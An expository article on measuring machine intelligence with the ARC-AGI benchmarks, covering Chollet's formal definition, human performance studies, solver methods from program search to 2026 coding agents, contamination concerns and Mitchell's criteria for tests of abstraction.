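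The formal version of this idea separates an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces for a task. In ARC, the system studies the examples to find a rule, and the skill program applies that rule to turn new inputs into outputs. Chollet measures information by algorithmic complexity. *H*(*s*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s*, and *H*(*s* | *r*) is the length of the shortest one that does so given *r*.

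Let Sol be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, *S*₀ the system before training, and Fit the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Generalisation difficulty is then

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{Fit}, S_0)}{H(\text{Sol})}.$$

This is the share of the solution still missing once you have the initial system and the simplest program that fits the examples. (Chollet describes it as the share that those two explain, but his formula gives the remainder.) Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The very simple rule "true if above zero" fits both examples, but it fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

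Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before training:

$$P = \frac{H(\text{Sol}) - H(\text{Sol} \mid S_0)}{H(\text{Sol})}.$$

Experience adds up the useful information that is new to the system at each step *t* of training:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(\text{Sol})}\sum_t \big[H(\text{Sol} \mid S_t) - H(\text{Sol} \mid S_t, \text{data}_t)\big].$$

The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks, its scope, is

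$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\Big[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\Big].$$

Here θ is the level of skill required on task *T*, and ω is the value placed on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training *C* that brings the system to that level, with each weighted by its probability *p*. A system that succeeds only some of the time therefore scores lower.

Suppose that the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and that systems A and B both start with 200 bits of it. The training examples contain the other 800, but the simplest program that fits them retains only 300, which leaves a generalisation difficulty of 500/1,000. A absorbs all 800 bits in one pass. B absorbs 400 and needs a second pass through the same examples for the rest. B's experience is 1,200 bits, because 800 useful bits were new to it on the first pass and 400 on the second. System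 C has the whole solution built in. All three always reach the required skill, and ωθ is 1.

| System | Skill | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Contribution to *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank A, B and C equally, but by Chollet's measure, A is more intelligent than B, and C shows no intelligence on this task.

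### Human tasks and core knowledge

The result depends on which tasks are included. An earlier definition, in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), averages performance over a class of computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Chollet prefers to use tasks that matter to people, because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

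A fair comparison between people and machines on such tasks also requires similar priors. Chollet takes these from the theory of core knowledge, developed by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others, which describes four basic systems that people are born with or acquire very early:

- **Objects.** Things hold together, continue to exist when hidden and affect one another by contact. In ARC, a shape may slide until it touches another, or may need restoring where noise covers it.
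- **Goals.** Some things act for a purpose. A line in an ARC grid may seem to be finding its way around obstacles, although Chollet thinks that a solver might manage without this idea.
- **Number.** Tasks involve counting, comparing and sorting, with quantities up to about ten.
- **Geometry.** Tasks use symmetry, rotation, scaling, and the difference between inside and outside.

ARC excludes language, learned symbols such as arrows, and pictures of real things such as cats. The public training tasks give developers examples of all the assumed priors.

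### What changed in ARC-AGI-2

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) list several faults in the first set of tasks. Entries in the 2020 competition together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search, trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. Four competitions had used the same 100 private tasks and reported about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals very little, but developers who see how their changes affect the score can gradually fit a system to the hidden tasks. There were also signs that the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two sets hard to compare.

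The new version keeps the format. ARC Prize removed the evaluation tasks that entries had solved in 2020 and used human results to match the average difficulty of the three evaluation sets to within one percentage point. The new tasks tend to have larger grids and more objects, and most of the added difficulty comes from compositional generalisation, in four forms:

- **Several rules at once.** In one task, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape.
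- **Several steps in order.** The position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver can't place the last object without working through the others.
- **Rules that depend on context.** Shapes stack up on the left or the right according to the colour of their outlines.
- **Symbols defined within the task.** Coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes act as a key, and each shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

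Each of these forms makes a brute-force search longer, because a program for the task needs more operations. They also make the tasks slower for people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report on a later, interactive version, gives averages of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, although Chollet and colleagues had reported an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

### How well people do

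*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of ARC-AGI-1, recruited 1,729 people online. Most received five random tasks, and about ten to twelve people completed each task. After each attempt, participants learned whether their answer was right. The table gives the average percentage of people who solved a task and, in the last column, the percentage of tasks that at least one person solved.

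| Tasks | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Solved by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 59.9 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 98.8 |
| Public evaluation | 47.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 98.8 |

The two-attempt figures are the right ones to compare with machine scores under the current rules. They are somewhat uncertain, because about a quarter of the participants on the evaluation tasks left before finishing. The two-attempt average could be anywhere from 52.4%, if those people would have failed all their remaining tasks, to 65.4%, if they would have solved them all.

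Individual scores varied widely. On the evaluation tasks, 33.8% of participants solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. A smaller study, *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), found an average score of 80.1% on 75 ARC problems, with individual scores ranging from 13.7% to 100%.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 people in person, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task solved. Chollet and colleagues report that participants succeeded in 62% of their attempts across all the candidate test grids. For the tasks that remained after selection, the figure was 66%, or 75% when averaged by task. Each task in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two people.

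That last result supports the statement that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but it is partly a product of the selection, since ARC Prize dropped candidate tasks that fewer than two people solved. It also says little about any one person. If 30% of people can solve a certain task, the chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} - 10 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^{9} \approx 0.85.$$

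Such a task would probably count as solvable even though most people fail it. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of tasks based on analogies, shows the same gap in real data. For 96% of the tasks, at least two human participants found the solution, but average accuracy was 69%.

LeGris and colleagues distinguish competence, whether any person can solve a task, from performance, how well a particular group does under particular conditions. They consider competence the more durable measure, since better pay or a different group might change the average. Competence is the right measure for showing that a task is fair, but it is a poor baseline for a single machine because it pools the successes of many people. A model that scored 70% on ARC-AGI-2 would do slightly better than the panel's average on individual test grids but would fail many tasks that some panel members solved.

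### From the formula to a score

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly. A search may find shorter and shorter programs that output *s*, but there is no general way to tell whether one is the shortest, so *H*(*s*) is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter call the same problem the main drawback of their own definition. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function can even stay within a fixed distance of *H*.

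Gurevich also objects that the result depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Theorists usually ignore this constant, but it matters here because Chollet divides one length by another. If a solution is 100 bits long and one bit is missing, the generalisation difficulty is 1/100. In a language that needs a million more bits for every program, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

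Such a language is contrived, and Gurevich accepts that researchers could agree on one with little built-in information. He does not think the formalism is important to Chollet's approach, and suggests treating it as inspiration. Chollet had already written that the definition was meant to be useful, not to be the "one true" account of intelligence. He hoped that researchers would develop a computable approximation. The case for considering priors and experience does not depend on the formula, but without a working approximation nobody can say how much weight each should have.

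An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, which in Chollet's terms measures skill, so it doesn't supply that approximation. The benchmark is designed to hold the other quantities steady by giving every solver the same few examples and assuming only core knowledge. Chollet considers it impractical to measure priors fully, and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar. This condition is hard to meet when comparing a person with a language model trained on much of the internet.

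Experience has also proved hard to control. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, concede that a model can overfit even to private tasks if they resemble the public ones and the model has trained on enough public data. As evidence, they cite a Gemini model that used ARC's colour scheme, calling the digit 3 green and 6 magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They believe such familiarity helps models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but can't tell by how much.

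The score also leaves out generalisation difficulty, as Chollet acknowledged in 2019. This matters for the small task with the coloured cells, where the simplest program that fits the three examples probably also solves the test. If so, the task's generalisation difficulty is zero, and solving it shows no intelligence according to the formula. Chollet did not expect the simplest program to work on most ARC tasks, but nobody has measured how often it does.

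ARC Prize now reports the cost per task beside each score, and its *ARC-AGI-2* overview presents this as a measure of efficiency. However, Chollet's formula concerns how efficiently a system uses information. It omits the efficient use of computing power, which he lists as a separate quantity. A system could be cheap to run because its developers had already trained it on millions of similar puzzles. In the 2019 paper, Chollet suggested a format closer to his definition, in which solvers would request new examples and be scored on how much feedback they needed. In December 2024, after an OpenAI model scored highly on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

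The choice of priors is also open to dispute. Spelke and Katherine Kinzler suggested a possible fifth system of core knowledge, for recognising social partners, which ARC leaves out. Chollet accepts that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, and that ARC may not capture it correctly. People also see a coloured picture, whereas a language model may receive rows of digits and have to work out which cells are neighbours. Chollet argues that a system with fewer priors than the test assumes is at a disadvantage, and that developers should build in core knowledge.

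The human studies tested adults, so they can't show that core knowledge is enough to solve the tasks. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between success on ARC-AGI-2 and a person's occupation, mathematical background or experience with programming or puzzles, which is some evidence that the tasks don't require specialist knowledge. But nearly every adult has watched a ball bounce off a wall, and that experience may make it easier to recognise a line that rebounds from an obstacle.

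## How programs and language models came to solve ARC

ARC took much longer to solve than CLEVR. Nearly five years after Chollet published it, the best score on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 was still 33%. The ARChitects team won the 2024 contest with 53.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). Two years later, ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The methods behind this rise learn about the puzzles from different sources, which affects what their scores mean.

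### Searching through hand-written operations

The first method to have some success treats each task as a program to be found. A programmer writes a set of operations on grids, such as "crop to the largest object" or "reflect left to right". The computer tries them in many combinations and keeps any sequence that turns every example input into its output. For the small task in which one coloured cell fills the whole grid, two operations could be enough, one to find the colour that isn't background and one to fill the grid with it.

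Searching for the right chain of operations quickly becomes infeasible as rules get longer. With 100 operations, there are a million chains of three and a trillion chains of six. Icecuber, the winner of the 2020 contest, scored 17.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet and colleagues. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because ARC Prize had removed the evaluation tasks that the 2020 entries could solve.

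The operations also come from people who have looked at ARC tasks. *F3-AGI v4.0* (2026) describes a search program that solved 19 of the 50 ARC-AGI-1 tasks used during its development, but only 38 of 350 that its developers had not inspected. On those 350 tasks, it found 42 programs that fit all the examples, and 38 of them also gave the right answer to the test. A program that fit the examples was therefore usually right, but the search seldom found one for tasks the developers had not seen.

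In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far search can go without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, evolves programs and keeps those that are short and make few errors. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 for $0.000035 each. That is far above Icecuber's score on the semi-private tasks, although anyone can study the public ones.

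### Training on the task itself

The ARChitects used a language model and trained it further on each hidden task during the contest run. This is test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a task's own examples before it answers. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe the main steps:

1. Before the contest, the team fine-tunes a language model to write output grids as text.
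2. For each hidden task, the system trains the model again on that task's examples.
3. The model generates candidate answers, and the system abandons any partial answer whose probability falls below a cut-off.
4. The system rotates and reflects the task, checks how probable each candidate is in each version, and ranks the candidates accordingly.

Three examples are too few to train on, so developers create more from them. They hide the output of one example and have the model predict it from the others. They also rotate, reflect and recolour the whole task.

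The small task shows how much this can help. Its first example has a 1 in the top left corner of an otherwise blank grid, and its output is full of 1s. Rotating that example by 180 degrees and replacing each 1 with an 8 gives a grid with an 8 in the bottom right corner and an output full of 8s. This is the test question and its answer, even though the original examples contained no 8 and no coloured cell in that corner.

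The method relies on people already knowing that a rotated or recoloured ARC task is still a sensible ARC task. This holds even when the rule depends on direction, because developers transform the whole task at once. If shapes fall to the bottom in the original, they rise to the top in every example of a version rotated 180 degrees. With this help, the model learns something from a task that nobody on its team has seen.

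The ARChitects' system didn't learn enough to solve harder tasks. It scored 56.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 but 2.5% on those of ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, kept most of the ARChitects' design and trained a model of at most four billion parameters on 3.26 million samples made from synthetic puzzles and their variants. It scored 24.03% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 at about $0.20 per task.

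Case and Danger combined NVARC's system with AlexNot and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's released model alone and averaged 28.96%, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points across repeated runs of the same set-up. If Case and Danger used the same model, AlexNot's search may have added only two or three points, and some of that could be random variation between runs.

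### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed a reasoning model called o3. Berman reports in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that it scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, at $200 per task. Two weeks earlier, Berman had taken first place on ARC Prize's leaderboard with 53.6%.

The result was important because OpenAI had built o3 for general use, not as an ARC solver. But the high cost makes it unclear how much of the score came from better reasoning and how much from simply doing far more of it. The preview was also not a reliable guide to the version that customers received, which at its medium setting scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as the ARChitects' much smaller system.

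*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that an ARC task gives the solver all the relevant information in one fixed form and has only one correct answer. A system can therefore succeed by exploiting the given representation, without exploring its surroundings or deciding what matters. This reasonably limits what anyone should conclude from ARC, but it applies equally to people who solve the puzzles, and it doesn't show that o3 avoided working out the rules.

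### Refinement loops

Chollet and colleagues call refinement loops the defining theme of 2025, though Berman had already put a language model inside one in 2024. A refinement loop generates many candidate rules, tests each on the task's examples and uses the errors to produce better candidates. It repeats until a rule gives the right output for every example. ARC suits this approach because each task comes with examples that can be used to check a proposed rule.

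The rules can be written in code or in plain English. Eric Pang's system wrote them in Python and built up a library of reusable parts. Berman's earlier system also used Python, but the newer one wrote English instructions for a language model to follow. The newer system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. English may suit rules that are easy to describe but awkward to program. But Berman notes that language models had improved a great deal between the two systems, so the switch to English can't explain all of the improvement.

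The startup Poetiq built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by late December Poetiq had reached 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task. The 75% score is on the public tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 54%, and the newer model probably accounts for part of the difference.

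Reasoning models can also refine an answer without outside software, by proposing a rule, checking it and trying another if it fails. This can use far more computation than a task needs. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), while the Deep Think version used 138,000.

A loop can improve a model's answers only if the model can propose something close to the right rule. ARC Prize therefore concluded in 2025 that reasoning systems were reliable when the model already had enough knowledge of the subject and there was a way to check the answer. Many tasks outside ARC have no such check.

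### Small networks trained only on ARC

Other researchers instead trained tiny networks without internet text. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million parameters. It starts with the puzzle, a first answer and a set of numbers that store its intermediate work. The network updates these numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the process up to 16 times. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues give its scores as 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

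These networks learn a new task's rule by training on its examples, whereas a language model learns it by reading them. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers expand each puzzle into 1,000 variants and turn each example pair into a separate training item, including the pairs from the evaluation tasks. The network doesn't receive the examples again when it answers a test input, so it must have stored the rule in its weights.

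A network can tell the puzzles apart by learning a list of numbers for each one. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde does this with a small transformer that trains in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The whole run cost 67 cents, about a three-hundredth of what it cost to run the o3 preview on a single task. However, Vakde's score is for the public tasks, and such a network can't attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples.

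CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and trains on one task at a time. It starts from random weights and sees no other puzzle. Its training follows the principle of minimum description length, which favours the program *p* that gives the shortest total description of the data *D*:

$$L(p) + L(D \mid p).$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the length of the corrections it still needs. In the small task, "fill the grid with the coloured cell" is shorter than a list of three separate output grids, and it also predicts the missing output. CompressARC can't find the shortest program exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, so it uses a training objective that approximates the total length. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, at about 20 minutes per task, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

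These networks' scores show that a solver can get almost half of ARC-AGI-1 right without knowledge from the web, though large models may still use such knowledge to solve the same tasks. Small networks have continued to improve. In the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

### Where the scores stand

The table gives ARC Prize's scores for systems from different years.

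| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (2020) | 17.0 | 1.6 |
| ARChitects (2024) | 56.0 | 2.5 |
| o3, medium setting (2025) | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | 53.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | 89.0 | 61.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5 | 95.8 |

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the strongest models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table score exactly 98.5%, perhaps because they all miss the same item. ARC-AGI-2 still distinguishes smaller models, but the leaders score well above ARC Prize's human testers, who succeeded in 66% of attempts.

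The gap between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores has also nearly disappeared for the strongest models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, compared seven systems on both versions and found that all of them scored lower on ARC-AGI-2, losing between 23% and 77% of their ARC-AGI-1 score. GPT-6.2 loses less than 3%. Small models still lose much more, which suggests that the added steps and context-dependent rules in ARC-AGI-2 remain difficult for them.

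The annual contest is harder than the public table because entries cannot use a company's servers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires entries to run without internet access and to release their code and methods to qualify for a prize. Each entry has twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to attempt 240 hidden tasks, or about two minutes for each test input. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. A year earlier, NVARC won under the same limits with 24.03%.

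### How one 2026 entry works

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. The system runs several copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model, as coding agents on each task. Each agent has its own workspace, where it writes and tests a program to transform the grids. Because the agents work separately, one agent's wrong idea need not mislead the others.

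Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed output grids. This can help even when every program fits the examples. For the small task, one agent might write "fill with the coloured cell" and another "add the numbers and fill with the total". Both rules fit the examples, so the system has to judge which is more natural. It gets two attempts at each test input, so it can sometimes submit both answers.

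Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the contest's hardware. Four processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each have 96 gigabytes altogether. By Nguyen and Trinh's count, the model has 125 billion parameters, which would take up 250 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Frieder's system reduces this in several ways:

- **Fewer experts.** Each layer of the model contains many small networks, called experts, of which only a few handle any one token. The system drops some of them.
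- **Fewer bits.** It stores the remaining experts with three bits per number. Further training teaches the compressed model to imitate the original.
- **Memory outside the processors.** It moves the record of earlier text into the computer's main memory and keeps each agent's session ready while a program runs, so that the model needn't read the same text again.
- **Drafting.** A small model proposes the next tokens, which the large one can check faster than it could write them.

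Frieder also recorded the agents' work and used such records for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. One of the entries selected for final scoring used weights trained this way.

Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, not to any single component. A comparison with Nguyen and Trinh supports this. They used the same base model and hardware, and they also removed experts and gave the model a tool for checking programs, but their best score was 56.67%. The thirty-point difference must come from the rest of the system, including any extra training, though the two descriptions don't show how much each part contributed.

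Nguyen and Trinh had a clearer result with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They raised its contest score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how the system used its time. For example, it made one long attempt at every test input before starting a second attempt at any. ARC Prize had measured the original model at 42.4% with no twelve-hour limit, so the changes mainly let the model reach a score within the contest's limits that it could already nearly reach without the time limit.

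### Built-in operations and synthetic puzzles

Critics could call several of these methods shortcuts, though the label fits some better than others. When people write the set of operations by hand, part of each solution exists before the test begins. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) frames the question as whether the system worked out the mechanism or a person supplied it. For Icecuber's program, people supplied the operations and the computer found how to combine them. In Chollet's terms, the program has extensive priors, so its score is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same score from a system with fewer.

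The coding agents of 2026 differ in this respect. Python has no built-in operation for finding "the largest object", so an agent has to write one, and it can also write operations that no ARC specialist prepared. But the model was trained on a lot of code, perhaps including published solutions to ARC tasks, so it may be recalling a useful operation that Icecuber's program would have looked up.

Training on synthetic puzzles gives a system more experience. If a developer generates millions of tasks, some will probably use rules close to those in the hidden set, leaving the system less to work out. But Nguyen and Trinh found that adding puzzles doesn't always help. They generated 95,993 tasks from 12,000 distinct rules. Further training of NVARC's model on 1,920 real tasks had raised its average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, but when they trained it on the real tasks and all the synthetic ones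 together, it scored 28.61%.

This is evidence against the idea that practice on any large collection of grid puzzles is enough, but it doesn't settle whether practice on puzzles that closely resemble ARC's would be. The new puzzles were rather unlike ARC's. The output had the same shape as the input in only 10.2% of pairs, compared with 69.8% in the public evaluation set. NVARC's model had also already trained on millions of synthetic samples, so it may have had little left to gain.

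### Contamination and the hidden test

Contamination is harder to judge because companies don't usually publish their training data. The main sign of it is still that a Gemini model used ARC's colour names unprompted. ARC Prize infers that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material, but can't tell whether this was deliberate.

The model could have learned the colour names from public ARC material, so they don't show that it had seen any hidden task. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't solve a puzzle, but recognising the puzzle as an ARC task can help a great deal. A model that knows the source also knows that the digits stand for colours, so it has no reason to add them up, and that the rule will probably involve objects, symmetry or counting. It can then discard many rules that would otherwise fit the examples.

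People who trust the scores can point to the offline contest. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), writing about the contest for ARC-AGI-3, argues that offline scoring on undisclosed tests gives "an uncontaminated measure of out-of-distribution reasoning". The ARC-AGI-2 contest has the same safeguard. Its private tasks have never passed through a company's servers, and an entry can't look anything up. The leading models' scores in ARC Prize's public table could conceivably be partly due to leaked semi-private tasks, but Chen's 91.25% can't be. A system with no stored answers and no multiple-choice options has to produce each grid from the examples. The Decoder also describes both versions as saturated but says reaching that point took real breakthroughs.

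The argument is convincing about the answers but less so about the term "out-of-distribution", because the new private tasks share their format and assumptions with more than a thousand public ones. ARC Prize therefore suspects some overfitting even to tasks that no model has seen. It also accepts that reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training than earlier systems could.

Preparation for ARC probably isn't the only reason scores rose in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% as released, well above the specially trained winner of 2025. Its developer, Alibaba, may have trained it on ARC-like puzzles, but models of this generation also improved at programming and mathematics. A hidden test can't separate these explanations or show whether a correct grid came from the rule the task's author intended.

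CompressARC is the clearest case of adaptation, though it has one of the lowest scores, solving a fifth of ARC-AGI-1. Its design includes some knowledge of grids, but it starts each task with random weights and uses no other puzzles, so contamination can't explain its score.

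## Mitchell's argument about what a test of abstraction must show

A hidden test can show that a solver produced the right grid, but not whether it has the concept behind the task. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that most benchmarks don't establish whether a solver has the concept, and has proposed ways to build tests that would.

### What it takes to have a concept

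In her 2021 review of abstraction and analogy, Mitchell uses the example of a bridge. A vision system of that time could label a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge as "a bridge", but people can also understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song and bridging the gender gap. They know what would happen to a car that drove across a raised drawbridge, and they can make a bridge by resting a leg between a couch and a coffee table.

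Mitchell thinks that people stretch concepts in this way by analogy, carrying the gist of one situation over to another. In Quanta Magazine's *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*, she gives the example of a friend who describes an argument with his wife about loading the dishwasher, and a listener who replies, "the same thing happened to me". People understand that the listener had a similar experience, not an argument with the friend's wife.

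In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) turn this account into the criterion that understanding a concept requires being able to use it in varied contexts. Their example is "barrier", which covers chain-link fences, high prices, entrance exams and import tariffs.

Although these examples involve money, music and politics, Mitchell prefers to test machines on coloured grids and strings of letters. These closed domains make the assumed knowledge explicit. They also help to keep people from overrating what a machine has done, which is easy to do with real pictures and sentences because they mean much more to people than to the machine. Mitchell compares closed domains to the simplified set-ups that other sciences use to isolate a phenomenon before studying it in the real world. In a separate commentary, Mitchell says their purpose is to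 capture the essence of human abstraction without the complexity of real situations.

In Hofstadter's letter-string puzzles, for instance, a pair of letters may have to take the role that a single letter had before. Mitchell and Hofstadter wrote a program called Copycat to solve such puzzles, as a model of analogy in general.

### The argument in steps

Mitchell doesn't number the steps of her argument, but it runs roughly like this:

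1. Someone who has a concept can use it in situations that look unlike those in which they learned it, after seeing only a few examples.
2. A system can score high on a large generated test without being able to do this, especially after training on thousands of items from the same generator.
3. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the system has the concept.
4. A test of abstraction needs other properties, which make a high score unlikely without the concept.

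Mitchell's main example for the second step is the flaw in RAVEN's answer choices, but the step doesn't depend on it. Raven's matrices are useful as an intelligence test because people take them without much practice. Mitchell points out that extensive practice would ruin the test for a person, and that the networks that did well after such practice could not transfer the skill to any other task. In the Quanta interview, she describes a system that learned to play the video game Breakout far better than people do. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the system could no longer play well. Mitchell concludes that it had learned patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle.

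The move from the second step to the third needs an extra assumption. It matters that a system could pass without the concept only if this is reasonably likely. Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. If *C* means that the system has the concept and *S* that it gets a high score, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\text{not } C \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}.$$

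Suppose that, before the test, there is a 50% chance that a system has the concept. If systems with the concept pass 90% of the time and systems without it pass 80% of the time, a pass raises that probability to only 53%. If systems with the concept still pass a better test 90% of the time but systems without it pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 90%.

### Sameness and progression

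Odouard and Mitchell tried this on MRNet and SCL, two networks that did well on RAVEN. Both networks score each answer choice separately, so they could not find the answer by comparing the choices. The researchers trained them on 30,000 RAVEN puzzles, then wrote new puzzles by hand around two ideas from the training puzzles. In Sameness puzzles, something stays constant along each row, and in Progression puzzles, something increases or decreases. The table gives percent accuracy.

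| Network | RAVEN test (10,000 puzzles) | Sameness (210 puzzles) | Progression (80 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73 | 49 | 44 |
| SCL | 89 | 62 | 68 |

Both networks solved a Sameness puzzle in which colour stayed constant, but failed one in which number and shape stayed constant. SCL could follow an increase in the number of sides of a figure, but not an increase in the number of figures.

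Some of the new puzzles may test more than a new form of an old concept. In one that both networks failed, each picture has a shape inside another of the same shape. RAVEN's rules relate the pictures in a row to one another, so a rule that relates shapes within a single picture is arguably new. Part of the drop may also reflect harder puzzles. Odouard and Mitchell believed their puzzles were fairly easy for people but had not yet tested this.

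Hand-made variations also aren't drawn independently from a fixed source, so they don't meet the statistical conditions for estimating a model's error. SCL's 62% is therefore good evidence of a gap, but it doesn't measure how well SCL would do on Sameness puzzles in general.

Their second experiment used the runner-up in the 2020 ARC competition, which had solved 19% of the hidden tasks. It could solve a task whose rule was roughly "take the colour of the topmost stripe". It solved 4 of 14 new tasks about top and bottom, and 1 of 12 new tasks about boundaries. Odouard and Mitchell present these results only as an illustration, and there were too few tasks to support a stronger conclusion.

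### Seven proposals

Mitchell's 2021 review ends with seven recommendations. The original ARC, which she called promising, already followed most of them.

| Recommendation | Reason | Original ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Use closed domains | The assumed knowledge is explicit, and people are less likely to overrate the machine | Yes |
| Assume only core knowledge | Comparisons between machines and people are fairer | Yes |
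| Test each system in several domains | Research on a single domain tends to overfit to it | No |
| Allow little or no training on the domain | Abstraction means adapting what one knows to something new | Partly: 400 public training tasks |
| Make the solver produce an answer | Answer choices invite shortcuts, and a produced answer reveals more about the solver | Yes |
| Use hidden problems that people write and regularly replace | Developers can gradually fit a system even to hidden problems, and a system can reverse-engineer a generator | Partly: four contests used the same 100 tasks |
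| Measure robustness as well as accuracy | Accuracy on a fixed set doesn't reveal shortcuts | No |

Mitchell uses "robustness" to mean that a system which recognises a concept such as "steadily increasing" in one puzzle should also recognise it among irrelevant distractions, in more and less abstract forms, and with more elements or more complex ones.

Mitchell's rule about training is hard to apply. A system may learn core concepts beforehand, as children do, but may not practise on the test domain. Her review discusses Omniglot, a test in which a system sees one handwritten character and must recognise or draw others of the same kind. Lake and colleagues built a program that recognised characters at least as well as people did, but they had first trained it on characters from 30 alphabets. That training could count as learning what pen strokes are or as practising for the test. A language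 model trained on the web raises the same doubt on a much larger scale.

Having people write the problems makes it harder to produce many variations of each concept. In the *PotARCin* study, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues compromise by having people devise the rules and programs generate new examples of them. For each of 50 new tasks, a team member who had not written the task inspected at least 50 generated examples. This approach is close to the one Kuhnle supports in his case for generators, although a person still has to invent every rule.

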